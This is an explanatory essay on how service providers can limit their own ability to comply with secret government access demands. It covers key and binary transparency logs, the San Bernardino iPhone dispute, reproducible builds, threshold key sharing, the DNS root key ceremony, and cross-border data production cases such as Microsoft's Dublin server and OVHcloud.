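People can detect a false key by comparing safety numbers, but few do. Key transparency automates much of this check. The provider has to commit publicly to one list of everybody's keys, and each phone checks its own entry. Marcela Melara and colleagues published an influential design, CONIKS, in 2015. WhatsApp introduced such a system in 2023, and Apple added one to iMessage as an optional setting later that year.

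It uses a hash function, which computes a short code from any data, much like a file's checksum. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code.

1. The provider computes a hash for each entry in its directory, which pairs an account with its public keys.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one code remains, called the root. It publishes a new root whenever the directory changes.
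3. When Alice's phone requests Bob's key, the server also sends the neighbouring hashes on the path from Bob's entry to the root. Her phone recomputes the root and checks that it matches the published one.
4. Bob's phone regularly looks up his own entry and warns him if it contains a key that his devices did not make.

The check is short because each step up the tree halves the number of codes. With two billion accounts there are about 31 steps, since 2³¹ is a little over two billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for one key is about a kilobyte.

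A provider that wants to give Alice a false key for Bob can now either put the key in the directory, where Bob's phone will find it, or show Alice and Bob different directories, which will have different roots. Outside auditors can catch the second method if phones check their roots against the ones the auditors have seen. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, audits WhatsApp's directory.

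Key transparency makes it hard for a provider to obey an order secretly, but does not stop it from obeying. Bob may get the warning only after Alice has sent something private, and he has to realise that the warning is not about his new laptop. A directory of keys also does not show who belongs in a group, so the police could join with their own correctly listed account unless the app separately prevents the server from adding members. The provider also writes the app that does the checking, so a targeted update could turn off the warning. The protection is weaker still in a web page, because the server supplies the code that checks it.

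### Judging a "zero-knowledge" claim

Companies use "zero-knowledge" to mean that they store data without having the key to it. (In cryptography, the term means a way of proving a statement without revealing why it is true.) The companies' claim may be true of stored files without covering what they could collect in the future, so a buyer should ask about four things separately.

| What to check | Question for the provider | Evidence that would support the claim |
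|---|---|---|
| Past content | Who can open what you already store, including backups and anything that came from outside the service? | Past court orders that produced only ciphertext |
| Future content | Does any new data reach your servers in readable form, even for a moment? | An independent review of the route from the user's device to storage, and figures for real-time monitoring |
| Metadata | What could you start recording tomorrow if a court ordered it? | A design in which the data never reaches the provider, such as access through Tor |
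| Power to treat one user differently | Could you send one account different code, keys or settings without anyone noticing? | Installed software with a public log of releases, and a key directory that outsiders audit |

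## Stopping a forced software update

The developer of an installed program also writes its updates, and a government can try to dictate what goes into them. The FBI tried this with a locked iPhone in 2016. It made the demand in public, so anyone can read what it asked Apple to build.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police the same day. The FBI seized an iPhone 5C that Farook had used for work. Agents had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, the county health department, but not the passcode.

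The phone's operating system made the passcode hard to guess in three ways, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc* (2016). It could erase the keys to the data after ten wrong guesses, and the agents believed this setting was on. It forced a delay between guesses, which reached an hour after the ninth. It also required someone to type each guess on the screen.

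On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help remove all three barriers to guessing the phone's passcode. Her *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) suggested that Apple sign a special version of its software. It would run from the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data unchanged, and contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would work only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI submitted guesses remotely.

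The encryption keys still depended on the passcode and on the number set at the factory, and Apple knew neither. But a four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, so the phone's security came mostly from the limit on guesses, and Apple could replace the software that set the limit. The FBI could probably have written a version without the limit, but the phone would have rejected any software that lacked Apple's signature. If Farook had chosen a long passcode of letters and numbers, Apple's help would have been nearly useless.

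The government said it wanted help with only one phone. Apple replied in a customer letter, partly reprinted in Schneier's *Judge Demands that Apple Backdoor an iPhone*, that the technique "could be used over and over again, on any number of devices". Software signed for Farook's phone would not have run on another, because changing the device identifier would have invalidated the signature. But once Apple had written the code, the next court could have asked it to change the identifier and sign again.

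Some experts first thought that newer iPhones were safe from this method because a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, limited passcode guesses, whereas the 5C relied mainly on its operating system to do this. Troy Hunt recorded that the security company Trail of Bits soon corrected its analysis to say that Apple could defeat the later phones with a software update too. Apple told Schneier directly that the technique still worked on its then-current models. The cryptographer Adi Shamir, quoted on Michael Tsai's blog, said that Apple "should close this loophole" and could then really argue that it was unable to help.

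The court never decided whether Apple had to comply. The head of one FBI unit knew of an outside vendor that was almost 90% of the way to unlocking the phone, but only began contacting vendors after a meeting on 11 February, five days before the order. The vendor demonstrated its method on 20 March, and on 28 March the government told the court that it had got into the phone. *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (Pym, 2016) withdrew the order the next day. In *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the Justice Department's inspector general found that FBI leaders had testified accurately when they said they needed Apple's help, but criticised the bureau for not asking all its own experts sooner.

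According to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018), the phone contained only work information. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, told the inspector general that the bureau had viewed the case as "the poster child case" in its campaign for access to encrypted devices.

### Firmware that needs the owner's passcode

Google closed Shamir's loophole in its Pixel 2 phone. A separate security chip protects the keys to the user's data, and the chip's built-in software (its firmware) checks the passcode and limits how fast anyone can guess it. Willden (2018) explains in *Insider attack resistance* that nobody can upgrade this firmware without entering the correct passcode, even if Google has signed the new version. Forcing an upgrade, for example to refurbish a returned phone, wipes the secrets needed to decrypt the data. An order like Pym's could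 make Google sign new firmware for the chip, but if the police installed it without the passcode, nobody could decrypt the phone's data.

Willden said one motive was to protect Google's employees. Someone must have access to the signing keys, and a criminal or a government could threaten that person. There is less reason to do so if the person's signature cannot open a locked phone.

The chip still needs a way to receive legitimate improvements. *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019), a set of conference slides, describes how the Pixel 2 installs the new passcode-checking program on the chip beside the old one, then moves the secrets across when the phone next uses them. Replacing the old program directly would erase the secrets.

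Apple's *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* describes another way to tie keys to software. The hardware derives one key partly from hashes of the system software that the device loads. If that software changes unexpectedly, the hardware computes a different key and the data stays locked. A genuine update would also change the key, so the hardware first re-encrypts the old key in a form that the updated system can open. Apple's description does not mention a passcode check at that step, so it is weaker evidence than Google's that the company itself could not prepare a locked phone for altered software.

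A passcode requirement protects a locked phone whose owner is not cooperating, but it does much less for a phone in daily use. The owner will usually enter the passcode to install an update, and Google's rule covers only the security chip, so an altered operating system could copy the data after the owner unlocks the phone. The rule also does not stop an attacker who finds a flaw in the chip. Police can still pay a vendor to look for one, as the FBI did, though the vendor may not succeed.

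### Rebuilding the software to check it

The owner of a phone can't tell from a signature whether an update is the same one that everybody else received, because a company acting under an order would sign the altered version too. If the developer publishes its source code, outsiders can compile it themselves and compare the result with the update. The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because, for example, they insert the date or process files in an unpredictable order.

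In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian, a free operating system on which many servers run, would require new packages to be reproducible before they could enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. Debian also blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. Debian's volunteers had already made most packages reproducible. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that more than 98% of packages for the release due in mid-2027 already passed.

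An app store can break the comparison by changing the file after the developer uploads it. Signal supports reproducible builds of its Android app, but Reproducible Builds' *October 2025 report* (2025) describes how Google's Play Store had started adding attributes to some of the files inside the app. Greyson Parrelli, a Signal developer, saw no reasonable option except a more complicated comparison that would allow for these changes. Each difference the comparison allows is another place where a harmful change could go unnoticed. According to davek in *Binaries Under Doormats*, the check is unavailable on iPhones because Apple makes reproducible builds impossible for apps. This is a rival's account, since davek helped to announce Google's competing system.

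### Requiring more than one signature

Few users will ever compile a program to check an update, but their devices can do something similar by requiring signatures from several people who have each built the program themselves. Participants in a 2016 discussion on the blog of The Tor Project, which makes a browser for the Tor network, considered requiring signatures from k of n independent builders. Tor also hides who is asking for an update, so, as one participant pointed out, someone with a stolen update key would have to send a false update to random people or to everyone, rather than to a chosen target. If it went to everyone, it would probably reach somebody who checks.

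Most companies don't publish their source code, so outsiders cannot rebuild their products. During the San Bernardino dispute, computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed a method for such companies in Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*. Each phone would have the public keys of a large group of witnesses, which might include civil liberties groups, other companies and foreign governments. The phone would accept new software only if Apple and a minimum number of witnesses had signed it.

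The witnesses would make the software's existence public, and they would not need to understand the software to do this. If they received two different files labelled iOS 11.2.1, or a version that almost no customer had, security researchers would know which file to analyze. Splitting Apple's own signing key among several employees would not ensure that the software's existence became public, because a court could order all of them to sign and keep quiet.

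Ford's design also works on a phone that is offline. Many transparency systems rely on devices comparing records over the internet, which police can prevent by keeping a seized phone disconnected. In Ford's design, the witnesses' signatures arrive with the software, and the phone checks them before running it.

### How a public log works

Binary transparency combines this idea with a public, append-only log in which the developer enters every release. Devices can then reject, and researchers can detect, a version that is missing from the log. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* describes such a log for parts of Android. Each entry contains the file's hash, the type of hash, the package name and the version number, but not the software itself.

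The log uses the same kind of hash tree as key transparency, and the operator signs the root. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash, s, for each level of the tree. Together these hashes form an inclusion proof. Starting from the hash of the entry, h₀, the device computes:

h₁ = H(h₀, s₀), h₂ = H(h₁, s₁), and so on up to the root.

H is the hash function, and the two inputs swap places when the neighbour is on the left. If the last result equals the signed root, the release is in the log. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. An archived log of Google's Android apps is of similar size, with 1,797,152 entries, so a proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

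The operator could still try to delete an embarrassing entry later. A consistency proof guards against this by showing that the new tree contains the whole of the old one. Suppose the log doubles from 1,048,576 entries to 2,097,152. The old root should now be the left half of the new tree, so the operator supplies one hash, X, covering the new entries, and anyone who kept the old root can check that

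new root = H(old root, X).

If the operator had altered any old entry, the left half would have a different hash and the equation would fail. Checking growth by other amounts takes a few more hashes.

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show the altered release only to the police's target. Each log would pass its own consistency checks. Witnesses prevent this by storing the last log root they signed and co-signing a new root only after checking that the new log extends the old one. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)* recommends requiring signatures from a fixed number of witnesses from a known group.

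If a device requires signatures from k of n witnesses, any two sets of signers have at least 2k − n members in common. With 10 of 15 required, at least five witnesses would have to sign both of two conflicting logs, which an honest witness won't do. With only seven required, the operator could show one log to seven witnesses and the other to a different seven, and no witness would have to cheat. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that runs such logs, warns of the same problem when a user's device and the researchers who watch the log rely on entirely different witnesses.

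Witnesses check only that everyone has the same list. Separate monitors have to read the list and investigate unexpected entries. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* calls logs "useless without monitoring". Valsorda also notes that an operator could hide new entries from monitors by giving them an old root. Monitors can prevent this by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures.

### Logs in use

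The programming language Go has one of the most complete systems. Its log records a hash for every version of every module (a package of reusable code) that passes through Google's download service. The download command automatically checks an inclusion proof every time. Andrew Ayer, an outside developer, runs a service, independent of Google's servers, that watches the log and rebuilds Go's own tools from source.

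The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google has logged the system images of its Pixel phones since October 2021. In May 2026, Google also began logging its own Android apps and the parts of the operating system it updates separately. According to Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, if anything Google signed after 1 May 2026 is missing from the log, Google "did not intend to release" it, and any attempt to send out a one-off version "will be detectable".

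Google's log of Pixel software makes an altered update detectable, but the checking is mostly manual. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, owners must connect the phone to a computer, install several programs and type commands. Very few people will do this, and someone whose phone the police have seized can't. A few researchers who check their own phones could expose an altered release sent to everybody, but they would probably miss one sent to a single person. Google would be unable to target that person only if the phone itself rejected software missing from the log.

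Independent witnessing is also at an early stage. The post by davek calls Google's log "independently witnessed", but Google's page on the operating system modules says only that it plans to join a public network of witnesses. An earlier network watched a log for Android. Its successor consists of 15 small devices kept by custodians around the world, but Transparency.dev acknowledges that one team, TrustFabric, operates them and that the network relies on that team's reputation. The devices' open design makes tampering easier to find, but TrustFabric is part of Google, so a company worried about orders to Google would want witnesses run by other organisations in other countries. *The Navigli Staging Witness*, by Geomys, describes one candidate but warns that it is a test version and likely to have bugs.

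The iPhone's operating system has no comparable public log, although Apple publishes one for the software on some of its AI servers.

### Ways around these defences

The defences cover different attacks, so a designer who chooses only one will leave an obvious way in. The last column of the table assumes that the device itself enforces the log, which Pixel phones do not yet do.

| Altered software | Passcode-gated chip | Reproducible build | Enforced log with witnesses |
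|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded onto a locked phone in police hands, to allow unlimited guesses | Stops it | No help, since the owner can't compare files | Stops it only if the company keeps the software out of the log |
| Sent secretly to one user | Little help | Reveals it if that user compares files | Stops it, or makes it public |
| Sent openly to everybody | Little help | Shows whether it matches the published code | Records it |
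| Contains a flaw disguised as a mistake | Little help | No help if the flaw is in the published code | Records it |

The log's main limitation is that, like key transparency, it hinders only secret compliance. The San Bernardino order was public from the first day, so Apple could have logged the FBI's software, collected the witnesses' signatures and unlocked the phone. A log also would not hinder compliance with a law that openly required every messaging app to include a means of access.

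A publicly released update can still have a secret purpose. A log entry proves that a file exists, but someone still has to obtain the file and work out what it does. This is slow when the source code is closed, and it can fail even when the code is open. A maintainer spent three years working a backdoor into xz, a compression tool used throughout Linux, before Andres Freund found it by chance in March 2024 while investigating a small slowdown. Julien Malka, a researcher, has since argued that reproducible builds could have helped to catch it. Ford gives the example of a random number generator in Juniper Networks' routers that contained a backdoor apparently designed by the NSA. An unknown attacker took over the backdoor by changing the key needed to use it. Someone ordered to weaken a product could choose a flaw of this kind and later call it a bug.

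Settings that the company controls from its server are another gap. Many apps contain features that the company can switch on for a single account, so the program on the target's phone can match the log exactly and still behave differently from everyone else's. To close this gap, the developer has to log the settings too, or leave out any feature that would be dangerous if switched on for one person.

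The rumoured attacks on elliptic curves would also affect app logs, because Google's archived log used P-256 signatures and its replacement uses Ed25519, another elliptic-curve method. An attacker who could forge such signatures could sign a false root, and witnesses using the same method would add no protection. The hash tree does not depend on elliptic curves, so anyone with a copy of the old root could still detect a change to past entries.

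Finally, a state can order the company to change the rules of the log. The company writes the software that checks the inclusion proof, so it could release an update that accepts a second log, replaces the witnesses or drops the check. If phones already enforce the log, they will accept this update only after the company has published it, which gives researchers a chance to object before the company can release anything secretly. But researchers would have to distinguish the update from legitimate changes that look much the same, such as Google's move of its app log to a new format and a new signing key in 2026.

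## Dividing a key among several holders

A company that needs a key for its daily work can't destroy it, but it can ensure that nobody can use it alone. In threshold custody, n holders each have a share of the key, and using it requires any k of them. A 3-of-5 arrangement has five holders and needs three.

Dividing a key is a weaker form of inability than having no key, because three willing holders can still comply with an access demand. An order served on one holder, or on the company, succeeds if it also brings in enough of the other holders.

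### Splitting a secret number

Adi Shamir, the cryptographer who urged Apple to close its update loophole, published the standard method for dividing a key in *How to Share a Secret* in 1979. With padlocks, a cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method relies instead on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

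Suppose the secret is 42, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer, the person who splits the secret, picks a random slope, here 17, and computes three points on the line f(x) = 42 + 17x:

f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76, f(3) = 93.

Each holder gets one of these numbers. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The first two holders can see that the line rises by 76 − 59 = 17 with each step, so they subtract 17 from 59 and get 42. The first and third holders can compute (3 × 59 − 93) / 2, which is also 42.

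To keep a single share from revealing anything about the secret, the dealer works modulo 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. The first holder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 59. The slope could be 17 if the secret is 42, or 96 if the secret is 60, because 60 + 96 = 156 and 156 − 97 = 59. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 97 remain equally likely. Neither more computing power nor an attack on elliptic curves would help the holder narrow them down.

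Real systems use a prime far larger than 97, because anyone could try all 97 possible secrets. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve that takes more points to determine. Three points determine a parabola, so in a 3-of-5 arrangement the dealer gives each of the five holders one point on a parabola.

### Using a key without putting it back together

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive has a card with one share of the signing key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Because the machine briefly holds the whole key, a court could order the company to alter the machine to keep a copy, much as Hushmail apparently captured passphrases at login.

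Threshold decryption avoids that moment. In the elliptic-curve calculation that Alice's and Bob's phones performed, a private key a had the public key A = aG. Anyone can encrypt a message to that public key by picking a random number b, encrypting the message with a key computed from abG, and sending B = bG along with it. Decrypting the message requires aB, which equals abG. Suppose a is 42, three holders have the shares 59, 76 and 93, and the points on this small curve repeat after 97 additions.

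1. The first holder computes 59B and the second computes 76B.
2. Both send their results to the machine that will open the message.
3. The machine computes 2(59B) − 76B = 42B, which is aB.

The machine can now open this message but no others. It can't recover 42, because it can't work back from 59B to 59 on a curve of realistic size. It does get the readable message, so threshold decryption protects the key but doesn't make the opened data any less exposed.

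In threshold signing, each holder computes part of a signature, and the parts combine into one signature that anyone can check with the ordinary public key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) requires this compatibility for new versions of NIST's signature methods. A phone maker could therefore divide its update key without changing any phones. But the finished signature generally doesn't show how many holders took part, so customers can't use it to confirm that the company divided the key. Ford's witness design avoids this problem because the phone checks each witness's signature.

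### Creating and refreshing the shares

A dealer who splits a key has seen all of it and could have kept a copy. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder secretly picks a line and gives every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds the points they received to the one from their own line.

| | Line | Point for holder 1 | Point for holder 2 | Point for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
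| Holder 1 picks | 10 + 5x | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Holder 2 picks | 20 + 4x | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| Holder 3 picks | 12 + 8x | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 42 + 17x | 59 | 76 | 93 |

The totals are the same shares as before, but nobody has ever known the key, 42, because it is the sum of 10, 20 and 12 and each holder knew only one of those numbers. To make the public key, the holders publish 10G, 20G and 12G, which add up to 42G. A real protocol must also detect a holder who hands out points that don't lie on one line.

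The holders can replace their shares without changing the key by adding a random line through the origin to the original line. If they add 30x, the new shares modulo 97 are 89, 39 and 86. The first two still give 42, since 2 × 89 − 39 = 139 and 139 − 97 = 42. Combining the old first share, 59, with the new second share, 39, gives 79 instead of 42. So a government that obtains one share this year and another next year cannot recover the key if the holders replaced their shares in between and deleted the old ones. An order to preserve data could prevent the deletion.

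NIST has no standard for threshold schemes yet. In January 2026 it published a call for designs, which will be studied publicly and may lead to recommendations later. NIST says teams had submitted 60 preview proposals by October, including several for threshold versions of ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. Complete designs were originally due on 19 October, but NIST decided to confirm that date only after the last preview talks on 13 October. It expected to publish a first assessment in about 2027. Each team must prove that its scheme stays secure when some holders actively cheat. NIST asks only for a discussion of how shares are refreshed, so a company that depends on refreshing has to examine that part of a design itself.

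### The reach rule

Let r be the number of shares that one authority can obtain or control, whether by law or by force. Two limits follow.

- To keep the key secret from that authority, r must be at most k − 1.
- To stop it from blocking use of the key, the other holders must still have k shares between them, so r must be at most n − k.

In a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three holders can use the key, so an authority that can compel only two of them can neither force its use nor block it. If three of the holders live in one country, its government can make them use the key. It can also order them to do nothing, which leaves too few holders abroad to act. Preventing both takes at least 2r + 1 holders, where r is the number an authority can compel, so five are needed if it can compel two.

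| Arrangement | Most shares an authority can reach without getting the key | Most it can reach without being able to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3-of-7 | 2 | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 |

The second limit assumes that the remaining holders can carry on without an uncooperative one. Brandão and Peralta accept schemes in which a cheating participant can abort a signing attempt, as long as the key stays secret. In such a scheme, one holder under orders might cause long delays unless the others can identify and exclude that holder.

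The threshold has to be a number of shares rather than holders, because one person may have several shares. Shamir suggests giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, with three shares needed to sign. An order to the president alone would then be enough to get a signature.

Who employs the holders matters as much as where they live. If one company employs all five, a court with power over that company can order it to instruct them all, even if they work in five countries. An employee might disobey, but the company would then be relying on that employee's refusal rather than on its own inability to comply. Governments that cooperate, as Canada and the United States did in the Hushmail case, should also count as one authority.

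Multichain, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, failed this test in 2023. Its system was supposed to divide control of the funds among several servers. Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and confiscated his devices. The team then disclosed that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account, which only he could access, as Blockworks' *Multichain* reported. This locked the team out and put every share within reach of the police. One security researcher told DL News that people could easily have found out beforehand that the service relied on "a single cloud account or a single legal entity".

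### The internet's root key

The best-documented quorum protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. A root key signs the keys at the top of the system so computers can detect forged answers. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, normally uses the root key four times a year in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure that it broadcasts live.

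The DNS root zone's key-signing key is kept in a hardware security module. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), issued by the part of ICANN that runs the key ceremonies, requires three of seven officers to activate the module and to stay while it is active. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with those that run the system. Seven other people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five shares can restore that key. These shareholders must prove every year that they still have their shares.

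Three officers have to switch on the machine, but it contains the whole root key, so this is not threshold signing. The officers' smart cards stay in deposit boxes inside the facility, and each officer carries only the metal key to a box, according to slides from RIPE NCC (2020), Europe's internet address registry. IANA publishes the PIN in its policy, and it is 11223344 for every card. Everything needed to use the root key is therefore inside the building except the metal keys, and the boxes can be drilled open without them.

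ICANN considered doing that in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, told a mailing list that staff could hold the ceremony alone after collecting three officers' keys or drilling open their boxes. Davies added that the facilities had been designed to allow this. Myasoedov (2020) replied that opening the boxes without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement.

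According to the news site Domain Incite, the officers for the facility in El Segundo, California, lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, and four of them mailed their keys. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that different staff members looked after different credentials, and that seven people would carry out the ceremony on site while the officers took part remotely. ICANN planned to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year.

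ICANN had a good reason to do this, since the internet needed new signatures by July, and the broadcast made secret misuse difficult. But a court could order an organisation to use its emergency procedure, so that procedure matters more than the normal one when judging whether the organisation is really unable to comply. Where the equipment is kept also matters more than where the officers live. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) took place in Culpeper, Virginia, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) in El Segundo, so American authorities could physically reach the modules and cards at both sites.

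### Backup vaults and destroyed administrator cards

Some companies use a quorum of machines instead of people. Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026) describes one that protects the keys to WhatsApp and Messenger backups. Its hardware modules are spread over several data centres, and a majority of them must agree on changes to their shared records. Meta said in *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups* (2021) that it spread the modules out to keep the vault running if a data centre has an outage. Meta runs every module, so under the reach rule an order to Meta reaches all of them. The vault protects users against such an order only if Meta can't override the modules' rules.

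Apple dealt with this problem by destroying the administrator cards for its key-escrow modules, which limit the number of passcode guesses. According to Apple, any attempt to alter the modules' software or access their private key makes them delete that key. Affected users then receive a message and can enrol again. In effect, nobody can now change the modules' rules, and Apple can't repair a flaw in them either.

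The destroyed cards controlled only the existing modules, so a government could order Apple to build a new set with weaker rules and enrol users there, which would be a capability order. Outsiders also have to trust that no spare card survives, unless an independent observer watched the destruction. ICANN offers better evidence of destruction because it published recordings of its two 2026 ceremonies, which included the destruction of four old modules.

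### Lost shares, careless holders and common suppliers

A high threshold makes a key harder to seize but also increases the risk of losing it. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an election in which three trustees each held a share of the decryption key, and all three shares were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his share. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the association had to void the election and run it again with a 2-of-3 rule. Under the new rule, the votes can still be decrypted if one share is lost, but two trustees can also decrypt them without the third, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

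Holders can also approve requests without checking them. An officer who attends a key ceremony a few times a year can follow each step, but a holder who receives hundreds of decryption requests a day will probably write a program to approve them. Whoever composes the requests then controls that holder's share. Threshold custody therefore suits keys that are used rarely, when each holder has enough time to find out independently what a request is for.

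Even careful holders may depend on the same supplier. If all five use one company's device, that company could send them software that displays a harmless request while approving a different one, or that copies their shares. Under the reach rule, no more than two holders in a 3-of-5 arrangement should use the same product. Using different products helps much less where every module contains the whole key, because an attacker then needs a flaw in only one of them.

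The holders also all depend on the security of RSA, because the root key is a 2048-bit RSA key. If the rumours of a weakness in RSA are right, an attacker might be able to compute the private key from the public key without approaching any of the officers.

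## Storing data and keys in different countries

The officers who protect the internet's root key live in several countries, but the equipment is in two American buildings. Many European cloud customers have the reverse arrangement, in which an American company stores their data in Europe. Whether an American court can get that data depends more on who can retrieve it than on where it is stored.

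### Possession, custody or control

A US court with power over a company can order it to produce anything in its "possession, custody or control", including records held abroad. Courts developed this rule for paper files. In the 1980s a grand jury investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records from its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank said foreign law barred it from handing them over, and the court held it in contempt.

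Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"*, distinguish legal control, which is the right to demand the data, from day-to-day control, which is the ability to get it in the course of ordinary work. They conclude from the case law that complete control of either kind would most likely be enough for a court to order production.

American courts disagree about what gives a company control of documents. Some ask whether it has a legal right to them, and others whether it can get them in practice, according to the University of Cologne's *Rechtsgutachten zur US-Rechtslage*, a legal opinion for the German interior ministry. One appeals court ruled in 1959 that a bank controls a branch's records if any officer could have them sent to head office for any business purpose. So a company that wants to lose control of its data has to give up both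 the legal right to obtain it and the technical means to retrieve it.

### Microsoft's server in Dublin

In the best-known dispute over this rule, US investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft email account under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Microsoft handed over the account data it had stored in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails on its server in Dublin.

In 2014 a magistrate judge in New York ruled against Microsoft. He reasoned that this kind of warrant works partly like a subpoena, because the company does the searching and no police officer enters a building. He relied on an earlier court's statement that the test "is control, not location". Microsoft answered that the emails belonged to its customer. It compared them to valuables that someone has locked in a bank's vault abroad. A court could order the bank to hand over its own records of transactions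 at that branch, Microsoft argued, but not the valuables.

An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, on narrower grounds. The court reasoned that Congress had used the word "warrant", meaning an order that traditionally has no force outside the country, and had given no sign that it wanted the law to apply abroad. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but doubted that a company's choice of server location should decide such cases. He urged Congress to update the law.

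Congress did so in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, requires a provider to disclose data "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States (PolicyRisk, *18 U.S.C. § 2713*). This left the Supreme Court nothing to decide, so it dismissed the case. Hemmings and colleagues argue that the Act mainly confirmed how courts already read the law, though lawyers can dispute that. Since 2018, storing data abroad has not by itself been a defence for an American provider.

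### Google's moving data

A year before the CLOUD Act, Google made Microsoft's argument in a Pennsylvania case. The FBI had two warrants for the accounts of suspects who lived in the United States and were being investigated for crimes committed there. Google produced the data it could confirm was stored in the United States and withheld the rest.

Google's network split some files into pieces, called shards, and stored the pieces in different countries. It also moved data automatically between data centres to improve performance, so a file could change countries between the day an investigator applied for a warrant and the day Google received it. Google said that for some services it could not determine where the data was at a given moment.

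In *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (Rueter, 2017), the magistrate judge ordered Google to produce everything. Only one Google team could open users' messages to answer legal demands, and all its members worked in the United States, so Google would gather the data in California and the FBI would read it in Pennsylvania. The judge also found that no identifiable foreign country's sovereignty was at stake, since nobody could say which country the data was in.

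The government had a strong practical argument because investigators did not know which country to send a treaty request to, and no Google employee abroad could have retrieved the data anyway. On Google's reading of the law, Google and its users could get the files but no government could. When the judge asked how investigators could lawfully obtain them, Google's lawyer suggested reforming the statute. A district judge upheld the order that August in *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-1 to Google* (Sánchez, 2017), and noted that every other trial-level court to consider the question had also rejected the appeals court's reasoning in the Microsoft case.

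Each of Google's shards is useless alone, like one share of a divided key. But one team under one court's authority controlled all the shards and could collect them, so the number of countries involved made no difference.

### The Canadian order against OVHcloud

Some European customers avoid American providers for this reason. A case in Canada shows that a European provider can face the same kind of order from a country where it does business.

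In April 2024, Canadian police obtained an order for data about four internet addresses that the French company OVHcloud hosted in France, Britain and Australia. They wanted subscriber details and metadata but no message content. The order covered both the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary. The subsidiary said it did not have the data, and the parent said it did not operate in Canada.

French law also forbids companies from handing over such data outside official treaties. The penalties reach €90,000 and six months in prison, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. OVHcloud offered to preserve the data while the police made a treaty request, and France promised to handle it quickly.

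A judge in Ottawa upheld the order against both companies in September 2025. According to privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), he found that the subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had once helped the police with an address hosted in Germany. He held that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, citing the group's data centres there and a website that presented the group as one global business. He accepted that the French law applied but saw no real risk that France would prosecute.

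The Canadian lawyer who wrote the blog, and who advises companies on such demands, thinks the judge confused cooperation with control. He writes that borrowing a tool from your parents for a friend does not give you control of it. He is right that a subsidiary cannot normally give its parent orders, but a court that looks at practical ability will treat past success in getting data as evidence of that ability. Apple's record of unlocking iPhones for police counted against it in the same way. A subsidiary that wants to be unable to produce its parent's data should therefore not produce it even occasionally as a favour.

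OVHcloud was appealing in December 2025, and Canadian law on the point is unsettled. Appeals courts in British Columbia and Alberta have accepted orders based on a virtual presence, but Geist (2026) writes that a Canadian production order has no force abroad and that Google, for example, is not legally obliged to obey one. He also explains that police dislike the alternative, treaty requests, because they take months and investigations of child exploitation and terrorism routinely depend on foreign platforms.

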